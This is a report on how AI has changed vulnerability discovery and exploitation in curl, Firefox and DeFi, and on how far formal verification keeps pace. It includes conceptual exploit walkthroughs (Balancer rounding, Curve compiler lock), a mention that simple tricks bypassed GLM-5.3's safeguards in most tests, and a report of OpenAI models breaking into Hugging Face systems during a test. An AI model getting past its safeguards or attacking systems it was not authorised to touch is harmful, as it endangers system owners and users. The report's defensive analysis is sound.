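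By May 2026, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total. It confirmed 81 between January and mid-November 2026, according to a post in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. AI has therefore changed curl's record almost as much as Firefox's, even though one well-known scan found only a single minor flaw. Rewriting curl in a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only the 14 of those 81 that came from memory errors.

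### More flaws, or more money spent looking

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws published by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It may understate how many flaws the organisations found, because organisations often publish a flaw some time after finding it.

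Spending could explain part of the rise. Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. If a company spends three times as much on a search and finds as many flaws per dollar as before, its count triples even though its tools are no better. Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (hired experts trying to break in) in under three weeks. Without the price, we can't tell how many flaws they found per dollar.

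Aisle offers another reason to doubt that the rise was entirely due to a better model. It claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But a model that recognises a flaw when shown the relevant code might never have found that code by itself. Pesoli and colleagues argue that replaying a known discovery skips most of the search, and so most of the cost. A fair test would give old and new models the same budget and the same unsearched programs. Epoch AI thinks the clearest gains from Mythos Preview in this kind of work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save experts' time.

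Epoch AI counted entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but the number of entries also depends on how vendors report bugs. Mozilla put 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 into three CVE entries. It has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so the same release would now add about a hundred times as many entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against judging security by CVE counts, since vendors don't have to list flaws they find themselves. Anyone comparing 2027 with 2026 should count fixes instead, and check whether the vendors' rules have changed.

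Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities counts only discoveries, so it doesn't tell us how many of those flaws anyone has fixed.

### The maintainers' backlog

Large vendors have coped by moving staff. Firefox's team spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the spring's repairs. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June, and it uses its Gemini models to automate finding, sorting and patching them, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026).

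Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI lets engineers fix flaws before criminals use them. Mozilla's ratings for Firefox 150 support this. Mozilla rates a flaw "critical" only if it is already public or attackers are known to have used it, and none of the 271 flaws received that rating. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

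Small projects have no spare staff to reassign. Early in 2026 curl stopped paying bounties because so many of the reports it received were made up by AI, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The reports soon became accurate, but the workload grew. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the function exists and does misbehave, someone has to work out whether any real application would use it that way. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that this assessment takes hours to days per report and that the fix is usually quick.

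In one week of October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. Even if each took four hours to handle, that would keep five people busy full time. Some critics of AI advised the project to ignore such reports. Stenberg replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most are correct, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to the flaws. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl and have promised those customers secure releases.

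Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent reports are below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix is released, but the project hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Researchers already use AI after each release to look for similar mistakes and incomplete fixes, and the new policy should make some of that scrutiny happen earlier.

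The curl team has repaired flaws fairly quickly. Within two weeks, it had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the November batch. Releasing fixes takes longer. The team received the Mythos report on May 6 and planned to publish the fix for the one vulnerability in it in late June, about seven weeks later. The makers of phones, cars and televisions then have to put the new version into their products. A company that depends on curl would help more by lending it an engineer to assess reports than by paying for another AI scan.

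### How many published flaws attackers use

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in 2025. Attackers exploited 256 of these (28.96%) on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues. VulnCheck also found that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year.

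The two percentages are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Suppose 40,000 flaws are published in a year and attackers use 400 of them, or 1%, by December. If attackers used 116 of those 400 on or before the day they were published, that is 29% of the flaws used but only 0.29% of all the flaws published. VulnCheck's 884 flaws also include some from earlier years that attackers first used in 2025, while its 1% covers only flaws published in 2025, some of them just days before the year ended. Both figures leave out undetected attacks.

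A company's system administrators can therefore patch most published flaws later, if they can tell which ones. Patching on publication day would have been too late to stop the earliest attacks on the 256 flaws. Not all of the 256 were zero-days, because a vendor may release a fix before the CVE entry appears, which may be why Google counted only 90 exploited zero-days in 2025. Just under half of those 90 were in products for businesses.

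The 1% could rise as exploits get cheaper, but cost isn't the only thing that has kept it low. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, far more than attackers used. Some were AI-generated code that made it harder to judge which flaws were dangerous. Attackers also have other ways in, as two industry reports from 2025 show:

| How the attacker got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
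|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Mandiant's figures cover only its own investigations where it could identify how the attackers got in, which may explain why they differ from Verizon's. Both reports mainly describe attacks from 2024, before AI could write serious exploits, so they provide a baseline. If criminals have since turned to AI-built exploits, the share in the top row should grow. But AI also helps people write phishing emails, so every kind of attack could become more common while the shares stay the same.

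### Attacks in which AI built the exploit

Four incidents from 2026 give some idea of how attackers use AI against conventional software, and how good the evidence is.

| Incident | What AI did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut office-printing software, August | Built an exploit by comparing versions from before and after a patch | Strong. Investigators traced the attacker from the download to the first victim |
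| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems during a test | Strong that AI carried out the attack, but no criminal was directing it |
| The exploit_agent tool, November | Designed to study updates and attack computers without them | Strong that a criminal had the tool, weaker that it caused the thefts whose data was on the same server |
| PHP2Shell, October | Unknown | Weak. Attacks began four days before the fix, but people can find zero-days without AI |

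In the PaperCut case, other attackers were already using the flaws when the patches came out, so this attacker's AI did not discover them. The other incidents do not establish that a criminal's AI has discovered and used a zero-day. Criminals may not need AI to find zero-days, because patches already reveal flaws that many victims have yet to fix.

Experiments indicate that far more people could now do what the PaperCut attacker did. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. They got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test browser without its sandbox. By October, Ament, Edelman and Barry were attacking real Firefox releases (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, access to fixes that Mozilla had published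 in its source code but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that needed only a visit to a web page. The attack could read any file on the visitor's computer and steal passwords saved in the browser. The model succeeded against six recent releases.

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it privately. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They have an interest in that result because they work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment is separate evidence that the model can do serious damage. Private use will also make attacks harder to attribute, because no AI company will have a record of it.

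Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the partners had a head start of about four months. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws and delivered the repairs in that time, but the owner of a chemical plant that updates its controllers once a year has to assume that attackers will have the tools before the patch is in place.

### How much harm followed

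None of these counts measures harm. Verizon and Mandiant report how intruders got in, not what they cost their victims. Only about 3% of the organisations that the PaperCut attacker entered lost control of their whole network, but one of those might have lost more than all the rest combined. A theft from a smart contract can be valued within seconds, while a hospital may take months to work out what an intrusion cost and may never publish the figure.

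Public statistics also miss some of the most skilled attacks. Pesoli and colleagues point out that vendors sometimes patch a flaw without anyone explaining publicly how attackers had used it.

Investigators could still publish more useful figures without putting a price on everything. For each AI-assisted attack, they could report how many organisations the attacker entered, how many lost data and how many days of service they lost. If AI mainly helps attackers get in, the number of organisations entered should rise faster than the other two figures. Defenders would then have a reason to spend money on barriers inside their networks, since those barriers would evidently still be working.

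### Whether DeFi moved first

| Development | DeFi | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds unknown flaws | October 2025: two zero-days among 2,849 contracts | From about summer 2025: hundreds of fixes in curl |
| AI exploits about half or more of a hard set of targets | November 2025: 65% of contracts new to Opus 4.5 | April 2026: about half of a set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine |
| Attacks become faster or more frequent | March 2026: CertiK's monthly count of crypto incidents jumps from 52 to 78 | 2025: the average time from disclosure to attack falls from almost two months to three weeks |
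| Investigators tie a criminal's exploit to AI | None found by Hacken in the second quarter of 2026 | August 2026: PaperCut |

AI began finding flaws in DeFi and conventional software at about the same time, and may have found them slightly earlier in curl. Exploitation began four to five months earlier in DeFi, but that lead had probably disappeared for some targets by November 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, each of which could give an attacker greater control of the machine.

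Attackers were already getting faster against conventional software in 2025, before crypto incidents jumped, so recorded attacks don't follow the same order. The two changes may also have separate causes. Forgotten contracts that still hold money could explain some of the DeFi thefts, and a few flaws that were kept secret for a long time can lower the average time to attack. Break-ins leave investigators more evidence than contract thefts do, which partly explains PaperCut's place in the table.

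Mozilla's monthly security fixes had already more than doubled by February 2026, a month before CertiK's count of DeFi thefts jumped. A browser maker that had waited for that jump would have started late. Mozilla acted because a model had found flaws in Mozilla's code.

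## What formal verification has and has not stopped in DeFi

For several years, DeFi projects have used formal verification in addition to searching for flaws, with mixed results. In November 2025 the exchange service Balancer lost more than $120 million through a type of contract that the security firm Certora had formally verified in 2022.

### Why contracts suit proof

A smart contract is small enough for a proof to cover all its code. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) covers 35 verified contracts, the largest of which is 24,009 bytes, just under Ethereum's size limit. Ethereum's rules define exactly what each instruction does, and researchers have written those rules in a form that a proof checker can use. Every instruction costs a fee, so no program can run forever. Only a contract's own code can change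 its stored data, although other contracts may call that code at times its developers did not expect.

The money at stake makes formal verification worthwhile. A contract's code is fixed unless the developers replace it through a proxy, so one proof can last as long as the contract does. The most important properties usually concern balances, which the contract already stores as numbers.

### One property, from specification to proof

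A basic token contract stores the total supply of the token and a table of everyone's balances. One property worth proving is that *the total supply always equals the sum of all balances*. The proof has two steps:

1. Show that the property holds at release. The contract credits the whole initial supply to the developer and nothing to anyone else, so the two numbers match.
2. Show that every call preserves it. A transfer subtracts an amount from one balance and adds the same amount to another, so the sum stays the same.

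Together these steps cover any series of calls, however long. The second step also has to cover odd cases. Suppose Alice has 100 tokens and sends 40 to herself. If the contract subtracts 40, reads the new balance of 60 and adds 40, Alice is back at 100. But if it reads the sender's and recipient's balances before changing either, it stores 60 and then overwrites that with 140. The proof would then fail, even though a test with two different people would pass.

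Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved this property for a token under several assumptions. The contract computes where to store each balance from the holder's address, and the proof assumes that no two balances are stored in the same place. It also assumes that the mathematical model of Ethereum is correct. The model they used passed Ethereum's standard tests, but two later proofs stalled because it returned nothing when a program read 264 bytes or more of memory.

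A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. In July 2023, attackers took about $37 million from three Curve exchange pools because of a compiler bug, according to *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026). The source code used one lock across several functions to stop anyone from calling a second function before the first had finished. The compiler gave each function its own lock, so an attacker could withdraw money and call another function before the pool had recorded the withdrawal. A proof about the compiled code would not depend on the compiler being correct.

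The total would stay correct even if a function let anyone move other people's tokens, so the developer also needs a separate property about who may move them. A RareSkills tutorial on verifying a similar token leaves out the function that accepts signed permissions, because the course doesn't cover proofs about cryptographic signatures. The developer could truthfully call that token formally verified, and a thief could still look for a flaw in the unverified function.

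### The rounding flaw at Balancer

Balancer runs pools of tokens that people can trade against, and depositors receive pool tokens that represent their shares. Some pools hold tokens whose values differ by a known exchange rate, so the contract multiplies each amount by that rate before calculating a price. The contract can store only whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so it has to round the result. When a trader asks for a fixed amount, the contract should round that amount up so that the trader never pays too little, but Balancer's code always rounded down.

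Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give a rate of about 1.058 from one of the attacker's transactions. At that rate, the error depends heavily on the size of the trade:

| Units requested | Correct value | Value after rounding down | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17 million | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

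Seventeen of the smallest units of ether are worth practically nothing, so a 5.5% discount on them is worthless by itself. The attacker made it valuable in three stages:

1. Swap borrowed pool tokens for almost all the other tokens in the pool. Balancer let traders combine many swaps and settle what they owed at the end, so the attacker didn't need to own any pool tokens.
2. Trade back and forth in the nearly empty pool, often asking for 17 units when it held 18. Each round of rounding lowered the pool's estimate of its own value, and so the price of a pool token.
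3. Buy back the borrowed pool tokens at the low price, settle the debt and keep the rest.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker takes $1,000 from the pool and owes 1,000 pool tokens worth $1 each. If rounding pushes the token price down to 10 cents, the attacker can repay the debt for $100 and keep $900.

The rounding was harmless in the earliest pools, where the multiplier only adjusted for different numbers of decimal places and left nothing to round. A comment in the code warned that this would change if anyone replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. Balancer's developers replaced it in July 2021 for one type of pool, and that September for the type that later lost most of the money. The flaw then remained in public code for four years.

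Balancer had released the same code on several blockchains, and other projects had copied it. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that an attacker took $128.64 million from six blockchains in under 30 minutes. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) counts nine blockchains. Balancer's post-mortem puts the theft at $121.1 million, of which defenders protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

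One attempt to contain the damage also missed a case. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how the team behind the Sonic blockchain froze the account of an attacker who had taken about $3 million from a copy of Balancer. The team did this by removing the currency the account needed to pay fees. But the stolen token accepted signed permissions, so the attacker signed one that let a second account move the tokens, then sold them.

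### What the reviewers had checked

Balancer lists 11 reviews by four firms, but only three of those reviews covered the affected type of pool or the earlier version it was developed from, despite headlines that 11 audits had missed the flaw. OpenZeppelin's second audit, for example, did not cover either, because it ended ten days before the developers added the earlier version.

Trail of Bits came closest. In October 2021 it reported a rounding problem in a related type of pool but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, so it marked the severity as undetermined. It recommended testing the rounding direction of every calculation. When the firm reviewed the affected pools in September 2022, the shared library of pricing formulas was out of scope. Trail of Bits now says the thieves used the same vulnerability it had reported.

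Certora carried out the formal verification between June and September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists the affected contract as in scope and reports that the work uncovered other bugs. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) names two properties that the firm had proved:

- users' pool tokens never add up to more than the recorded supply
- nobody can create new pool tokens without adding assets to the pool

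The theft could succeed without violating either property, because the attacker underpaid for pool tokens and neither property concerned their price. Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back must never leave the trader with more, and no user's action may lower the value of a pool token. Certora has a reputation to protect, but this account is an admission against its interest, and rekt.news' *Balancer* also reports that the 2022 proofs concerned solvency.

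Adding the missing properties might not have been enough. Certora had replaced the pricing formulas with simpler ones to make the proofs manageable, and says this can hide small rounding errors. A round-trip rule could hold for a simplified formula that rounds correctly but fail for the real contract. Balancer's third version, which did not have the flaw, is also too complex for Certora's tool to verify fully, so Certora checked the round-trip rule on a simplified pool and added tests. Anyone who relies on a verified contract needs to see the simplifications as well as the list of properties.

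### A flaw found before a theft

*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a better outcome at Miden, a system that runs programs privately and produces a short mathematical proof that each one ran correctly. Before reviewing it, Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build analysis tools, including a model of Miden in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

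The tools exposed an input that Miden accepted unchecked from the party running a program. A dishonest party could have used it to forge account holders' signatures and steal their funds. The Lean work also produced 95 proofs covering a large part of Miden's core library. Dahlgren credits the discovery to the combination of tools, so the case is good evidence for preparing a review this way but weaker evidence that a proof caught the flaw.

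### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed protocols

The best-known comparison covers audits, in which experts read and test the code, rather than formal verification. *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), and concluded that an audit can cut the risk by a factor of four.

Later figures are much less consistent. Halborn's *Breaking Down the Top 100 DeFi Hacks* (2025) reports that 20% of the hacked protocols had been audited, and that these audited protocols accounted for 10.8% of the losses. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, and reports that audited projects suffered 48% of the thefts and 55% of the losses. A third of the audited projects' losses came from the exchange Bybit, where an auditor had checked the contract but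 not the web page on which staff approved transfers.

Selection effects make all these figures hard to interpret. A project that pays for a review may have better developers, so a low rate of theft doesn't prove that the review helped. Such a project may also hold more money, which attracts better thieves. Suppose 100 verified contracts hold $100 million each, and thieves take $2 million from each of five. Another 1,000 unreviewed contracts hold $10,000 each, and thieves take $5,000 from each of 20. The verified contracts are robbed more often, at 5% against 2%, but lose a smaller share of their money, at 0.1% against 1%.

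Beyer cites earlier research in which six tools flagged 23,327 contracts as vulnerable, and attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Many vulnerable contracts go unexploited because they hold nothing worth stealing or because nobody has looked for their flaws.

Audit scope may distort the comparison most. For *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) read the audit reports for 68 projects attacked in the first half of 2026. In 46 cases, the attack went through something the auditors had not examined, such as a signing key, a website or code added after the audit. Those cases accounted for 94.4% of the losses, or 72.1% excluding Drift and KelpDAO. In the 20 cases where an auditor had examined the relevant code, the review was typically 18 months old. Two of the researchers work for a firm that sells wider reviews, and they acknowledge that a list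 of thefts can't measure how well audits work.

A fair test of formal verification would compare contracts of similar age, type and value, and record which properties each owner had proved. Without that record, researchers could classify the Balancer exploit either as a failure of verification or as a failure to verify the relevant property.

### Which losses a proof could have stopped

The thefts fall into four groups according to what went wrong with the proof, or would have gone wrong if someone had attempted one.

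| Failure | Example | Could a proof have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code contradicts a proved property | No known theft among those discussed here. Curve's compiler error could have caused one | Yes, if the proof covers the compiled code |
| Nobody proved the relevant property | Balancer | Yes, if someone states the property and the proof includes the real rounding |
| The code relies on a false assumption about other contracts or prices | GMX, a trading service, lost about $40 million in July 2025. It paid out ether midway through an operation, which let the attacker's contract act before GMX had updated its records | Only if the proof allows other contracts and prices to behave as badly as possible |
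| Key compromise | Bybit lost about $1.4 billion after attackers altered an approval page and staff signed the wrong transaction | No, though a proved limit on withdrawals could have reduced the loss |

Beyer's loss totals roughly show the size of each group. Stolen keys, deceived staff, compromised suppliers and hijacked votes account for 49.6% of the money lost, and manipulated prices and flash loans for another 12%. Access-control errors, faulty logic, arithmetic errors and reentrancy (calling a contract again before it has finished) account for 23.6%, and most of these seem preventable by proof in principle. Nearly all the rest came from bridges and forged or reused signatures, where the cause could be either faulty code or stolen keys. Proofs about contracts could therefore have stopped at most half of the losses, and probably closer to a third.

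Logic flaws account for a much larger share of losses if exchanges such as Bybit are left out. Immunefi attributes 89.1% of DeFi's 2025 losses to flaws in the logic of individual services and only 8.1% to stolen keys, according to CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading*. But in the first half of 2026, two thefts, from Drift and KelpDAO, made up 61% of the losses that Gattermayer and colleagues recorded, and both began outside the contracts' code.

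### What AI can now prove, and at what cost

Writing proofs used to be slow work for experts. Ethernal puts the price of some formal verification projects above $200,000. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write proofs for all nine of their large test contracts, including central parts of the exchange Uniswap and the lending services Morpho and Compound. Each proof took between six and 35 hours. Four needed only the initial instructions, and the most demanding needed six human messages. The whole evaluation used two $200 subscriptions within one month, or about $44 per large contract. That figure excludes the researchers' time and their library of 49,000 lines of supporting proofs, which other teams could reuse.

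The proof for Safe, a widely used wallet contract, had taken 18 hours. After small edits to the contract's source, the model repaired the proof in less than two hours. Adapting it to a different compilation method took 11 hours and 14 messages. OpenAI's own security filters interrupted the work more than once, and repeated blocks split one proof across three sessions.

These proofs establish that the compiled code matches a more readable description of it. A script drafts the description from the source, and an AI agent completes and tests it. This approach should catch a compiler error like Curve's, and while preparing two of the descriptions, the agents ran into a known compiler bug that random tests had missed. But if a contract rounds the wrong way, its description will too, and the proof will still succeed. Such a proof would have confirmed that Balancer's compiled code did what its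 developers had written. Someone would still have had to propose the round-trip rule and prove it about the description.

AI agents can also write properties, with less reliable results. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports complete specifications and proofs for 14 of 15 contract functions in initial runs, for about $172 in model fees. The researchers selected those runs, and the records don't show how many others failed, so this isn't a dependable success rate. PropertyGPT, which adapts properties from a set of 623 written by experts, reproduced 80% of the properties experts had written for its test contracts, according to Ethernal, but only 64% of its output was correct. It detected 17 of 24 past attacks and found 12 previously unknown flaws, which earned $8,256 in bounties.

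*Vero* (2026) suggests that specifications are harder to satisfy when they concern the state of the whole blockchain or the history of its transactions. In one blockchain task, piggybank, eight AI configurations each satisfied the same 17 of 23 specifications and failed the same six, which were the only ones of this kind. This is a single small task, but Balancer's flaw also became dangerous only over a series of transactions.

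A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so AI-written properties need checking too. *VerusEval* (2026) tests AI-written specifications for programs in the Rust language, including whether they rule anything out. A specification can pass that check and still omit the rule that matters, as Balancer's did. *Neuroforger* (2026) has a language model construct a concrete attack that breaks a stated property, and a computer then confirms that the attack works. This saves experts from investigating false alarms, but someone still has to state the property first.

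### Whether proof has kept pace with attack

An attacker can scan a contract for a few dollars, which is still far cheaper and faster than writing a proof. But AI has made proofs affordable for new contracts, whose owners can finish them before release. A proof that costs $44, or even a hundred times that, is a small expense for a service that will hold millions of dollars.

Choosing which properties to prove has not improved as much, but defenders could borrow attackers' methods for finding flaws. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that its AI reviewer, Heimdallr, could have detected 17 of 20 large thefts in advance, and analyses the Balancer theft as a case study. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a specialised agent from the security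 firm Cecuro found 92% of the flaws in 90 exploited contracts, while a general coding agent using the same model found 34%. In both tests, the developers evaluated their own tools on contracts they knew had been exploited, so the rates on new code are probably lower. Still, a team can turn each flaw these tools find into a general rule, then prove that the code contains no variant of that flaw.

Auditors are starting to combine formal verification with their audits. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) attributes this to better AI tools, though the firm sells audits. Certora has released a programming tool that checks AI-written contract code against safety rules as the AI produces it. Neither development helps much with contracts that are already public and can't be changed, because a flaw revealed by a failed proof can't be fixed.

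## Whether formal verification can keep pace in conventional critical software

When verification reveals a flaw in conventional software, the owner can usually send users a fix, which many smart contract owners can't do. But most conventional programs are much harder to verify than contracts. Until recently, the cost limited formal verification largely to small, specialised programs such as kernels and cryptographic code.

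### What makes most programs harder to prove

seL4, the best-known verified kernel, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, curl's 176,000 lines would take about 400 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because each part of a larger program can affect more of the others.

Ethereum runs transactions one at a time, while most servers handle many requests at once. This concurrency allows flaws that depend on timing. Suppose an account holds $100 and two payments of $80 arrive together. If both requests read the balance before either reduces it, both payments go through. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. A proof has to cover every order, usually by showing that a lock makes the dangerous ones impossible. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026)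 identifies concurrency and shared memory as what makes real software hard to verify. Benchmarks drawn from real projects in the proof system Coq, now called Rocq, include almost none of either.

Memory makes verification harder even when only one task is running. In C, the language of most kernels and much device firmware, a faulty line in one function can overwrite data that belongs to another. A proof about account balances therefore has to show that no write in the program can change them by mistake, even in code unrelated to them.

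Conventional programs also run on many kinds of physical processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) calls x86, the design in most PCs and servers, notably harder to model than RISC-V, which is newer and simpler. Leip's security firm, Zellic, works on proofs about compiled x86 programs. Programs also depend on operating systems, devices and other companies' services, and a new version of any of these can break an assumption in a proof.

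People disagree about what some programs should do. Suppose an infusion pump loses its connection to the hospital's network. If it keeps running at the last rate, a patient may get too much sedative. If it stops, another patient may lose a drug that was keeping their blood pressure up. Doctors and the manufacturer have to agree on a rule before anyone can prove that the pump follows it.

### Where conventional software has an advantage

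Some components hardly change. The published specification of the zlib compression format, for example, has stayed the same since 1996. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that specification. Because the specification is stable, the proof needs repair only when the code changes.

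A company that controls a whole system can also make it easier to verify. A bank can drop an old message format, send every payment through one function or process payments one at a time. The developer of a public smart contract doesn't have this control over the strangers and other contracts that call it.

Isolation reduces the amount of code that needs a proof. If a small verified component keeps two programs apart, a flaw in one can't directly damage the other, even if neither has been verified. seL4 is designed to do this.

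### seL4 and what its proof covers

A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs separate. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the essential parts of that job and leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to separate programs. Heiser (2026) describes seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its implementation is correct. seL4 now runs in security- and safety-critical systems.

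The specification describes how each request may change the kernel's records. For example, one program can let another read a block of memory only if the first holds a capability, a permission record it can't forge, that lets it share the block. The proof shows that no sequence of requests can make the C code do anything the specification forbids. It also rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, such as reading memory the kernel has already released. The original proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Later proofs showed that programs can't read or change one another's data without permission, if the system's designer has set the permissions correctly.

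seL4's guarantees hold only if the hardware works as the model describes and the startup code and a small amount of hand-written machine code are correct. The original proof also assumed the compiler was correct, though later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on seL4, so a pump's dosing program could still calculate a fatal dose.

Timing is another gap, because one program may be able to work out another's secrets from how long its own operations take, even if the kernel never shares memory between them. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on this problem and on the gap between what the kernel proof guarantees and what user programs need from it.

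Some changes to seL4 have required far more proof work than others. In the early years, the team added a request that combined several existing ones, which took a day to code and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took months to program and between 1.5 and 2 person-years to prove. Later, the team worked on a version for devices in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the proof had to cover about 500 C functions and needed more funding to finish. Until it was complete, users had to choose between the newer features and a fully verified kernel.

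seL4 has also done well under attack. In 2015, hackers working for the US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to take over an unmanned helicopter that used it. They started with control of one part of the onboard computer but couldn't get from there to the flight controls. This is good evidence for isolation, but it was one exercise with a limited number of people and weeks. Repeating it with current AI models would cost little and would tell defenders much more.

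### Flaws at the edge of a verified library

HACL* is a library of verified cryptographic code, and Firefox and Python both use parts of it. Its developers write programs and proofs in the language F*, then generate ordinary code from them. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that 245,000 lines of verified F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. The compiler supplies another 1,800 lines of supporting C code. Cryspen, whose founders include one of HACL*'s developers, says the project has had several bugs in nine years of use.

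That is a good record for widely used code of this size, and it is the main evidence that the proofs prevented flaws. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can count the flaws that failed proofs caught before release, and cryptography experts might have written careful code anyway.

Cryspen's newer libraries have had more trouble. Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs that formal verification did not catch, nine of them in code that nobody had verified. One bug stored a number's bytes in the wrong order on some machines and stopped Signal, a messaging service, from decrypting some messages. Another let a counter overflow, so the library could reuse a number that is safe to use only once.

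The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. For instance, one specification contained a wrong constant, and one proof about storing data was false. A proof checker should reject a false proof, but Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, found that Cryspen's build system did not check some proofs by default. The firm also found axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. A false axiom would let someone "prove" almost anything. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post, reports that only 58.4% of the deployed code for one encryption method, ML-KEM, had its proofs checked.

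Kobeissi's count doesn't show whether the verified code was safer line for line, which would require knowing how much code of each kind the researchers searched. A company choosing such a library should ask which files have proofs, whether the developers check them for every release, and what the proofs assume.

### What AI proved in 2026

AI has improved quickly at writing proofs for conventional software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a theorem from seL4. Both recognised the project, but neither wrote a valid proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports a specialised system that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in earlier work. By October, *RAIN* (2026) reported success rates above 90% on several sets of theorems. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent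 using GPT-5.4, did slightly better than the specialised system but cost more per solved theorem.

In all these tests, the AI received one theorem at a time, already stated. Two larger projects covered real compiled programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's verification of part of Signal. In the benchmark *Vero*, agents must write and prove whole programs spread over several files.

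| Work | Task | Result | Who wrote the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prove that library code never crashes | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, in a few weeks | Nobody from scratch: the researchers converted existing tests |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Prove the security of Signal's one-to-one messaging | Proofs of the main security properties, in four weeks | An AI agent guided by people |
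| *Vero* | Write and prove 43 programs | Best agent completed 27 | AI drafted, people reviewed |

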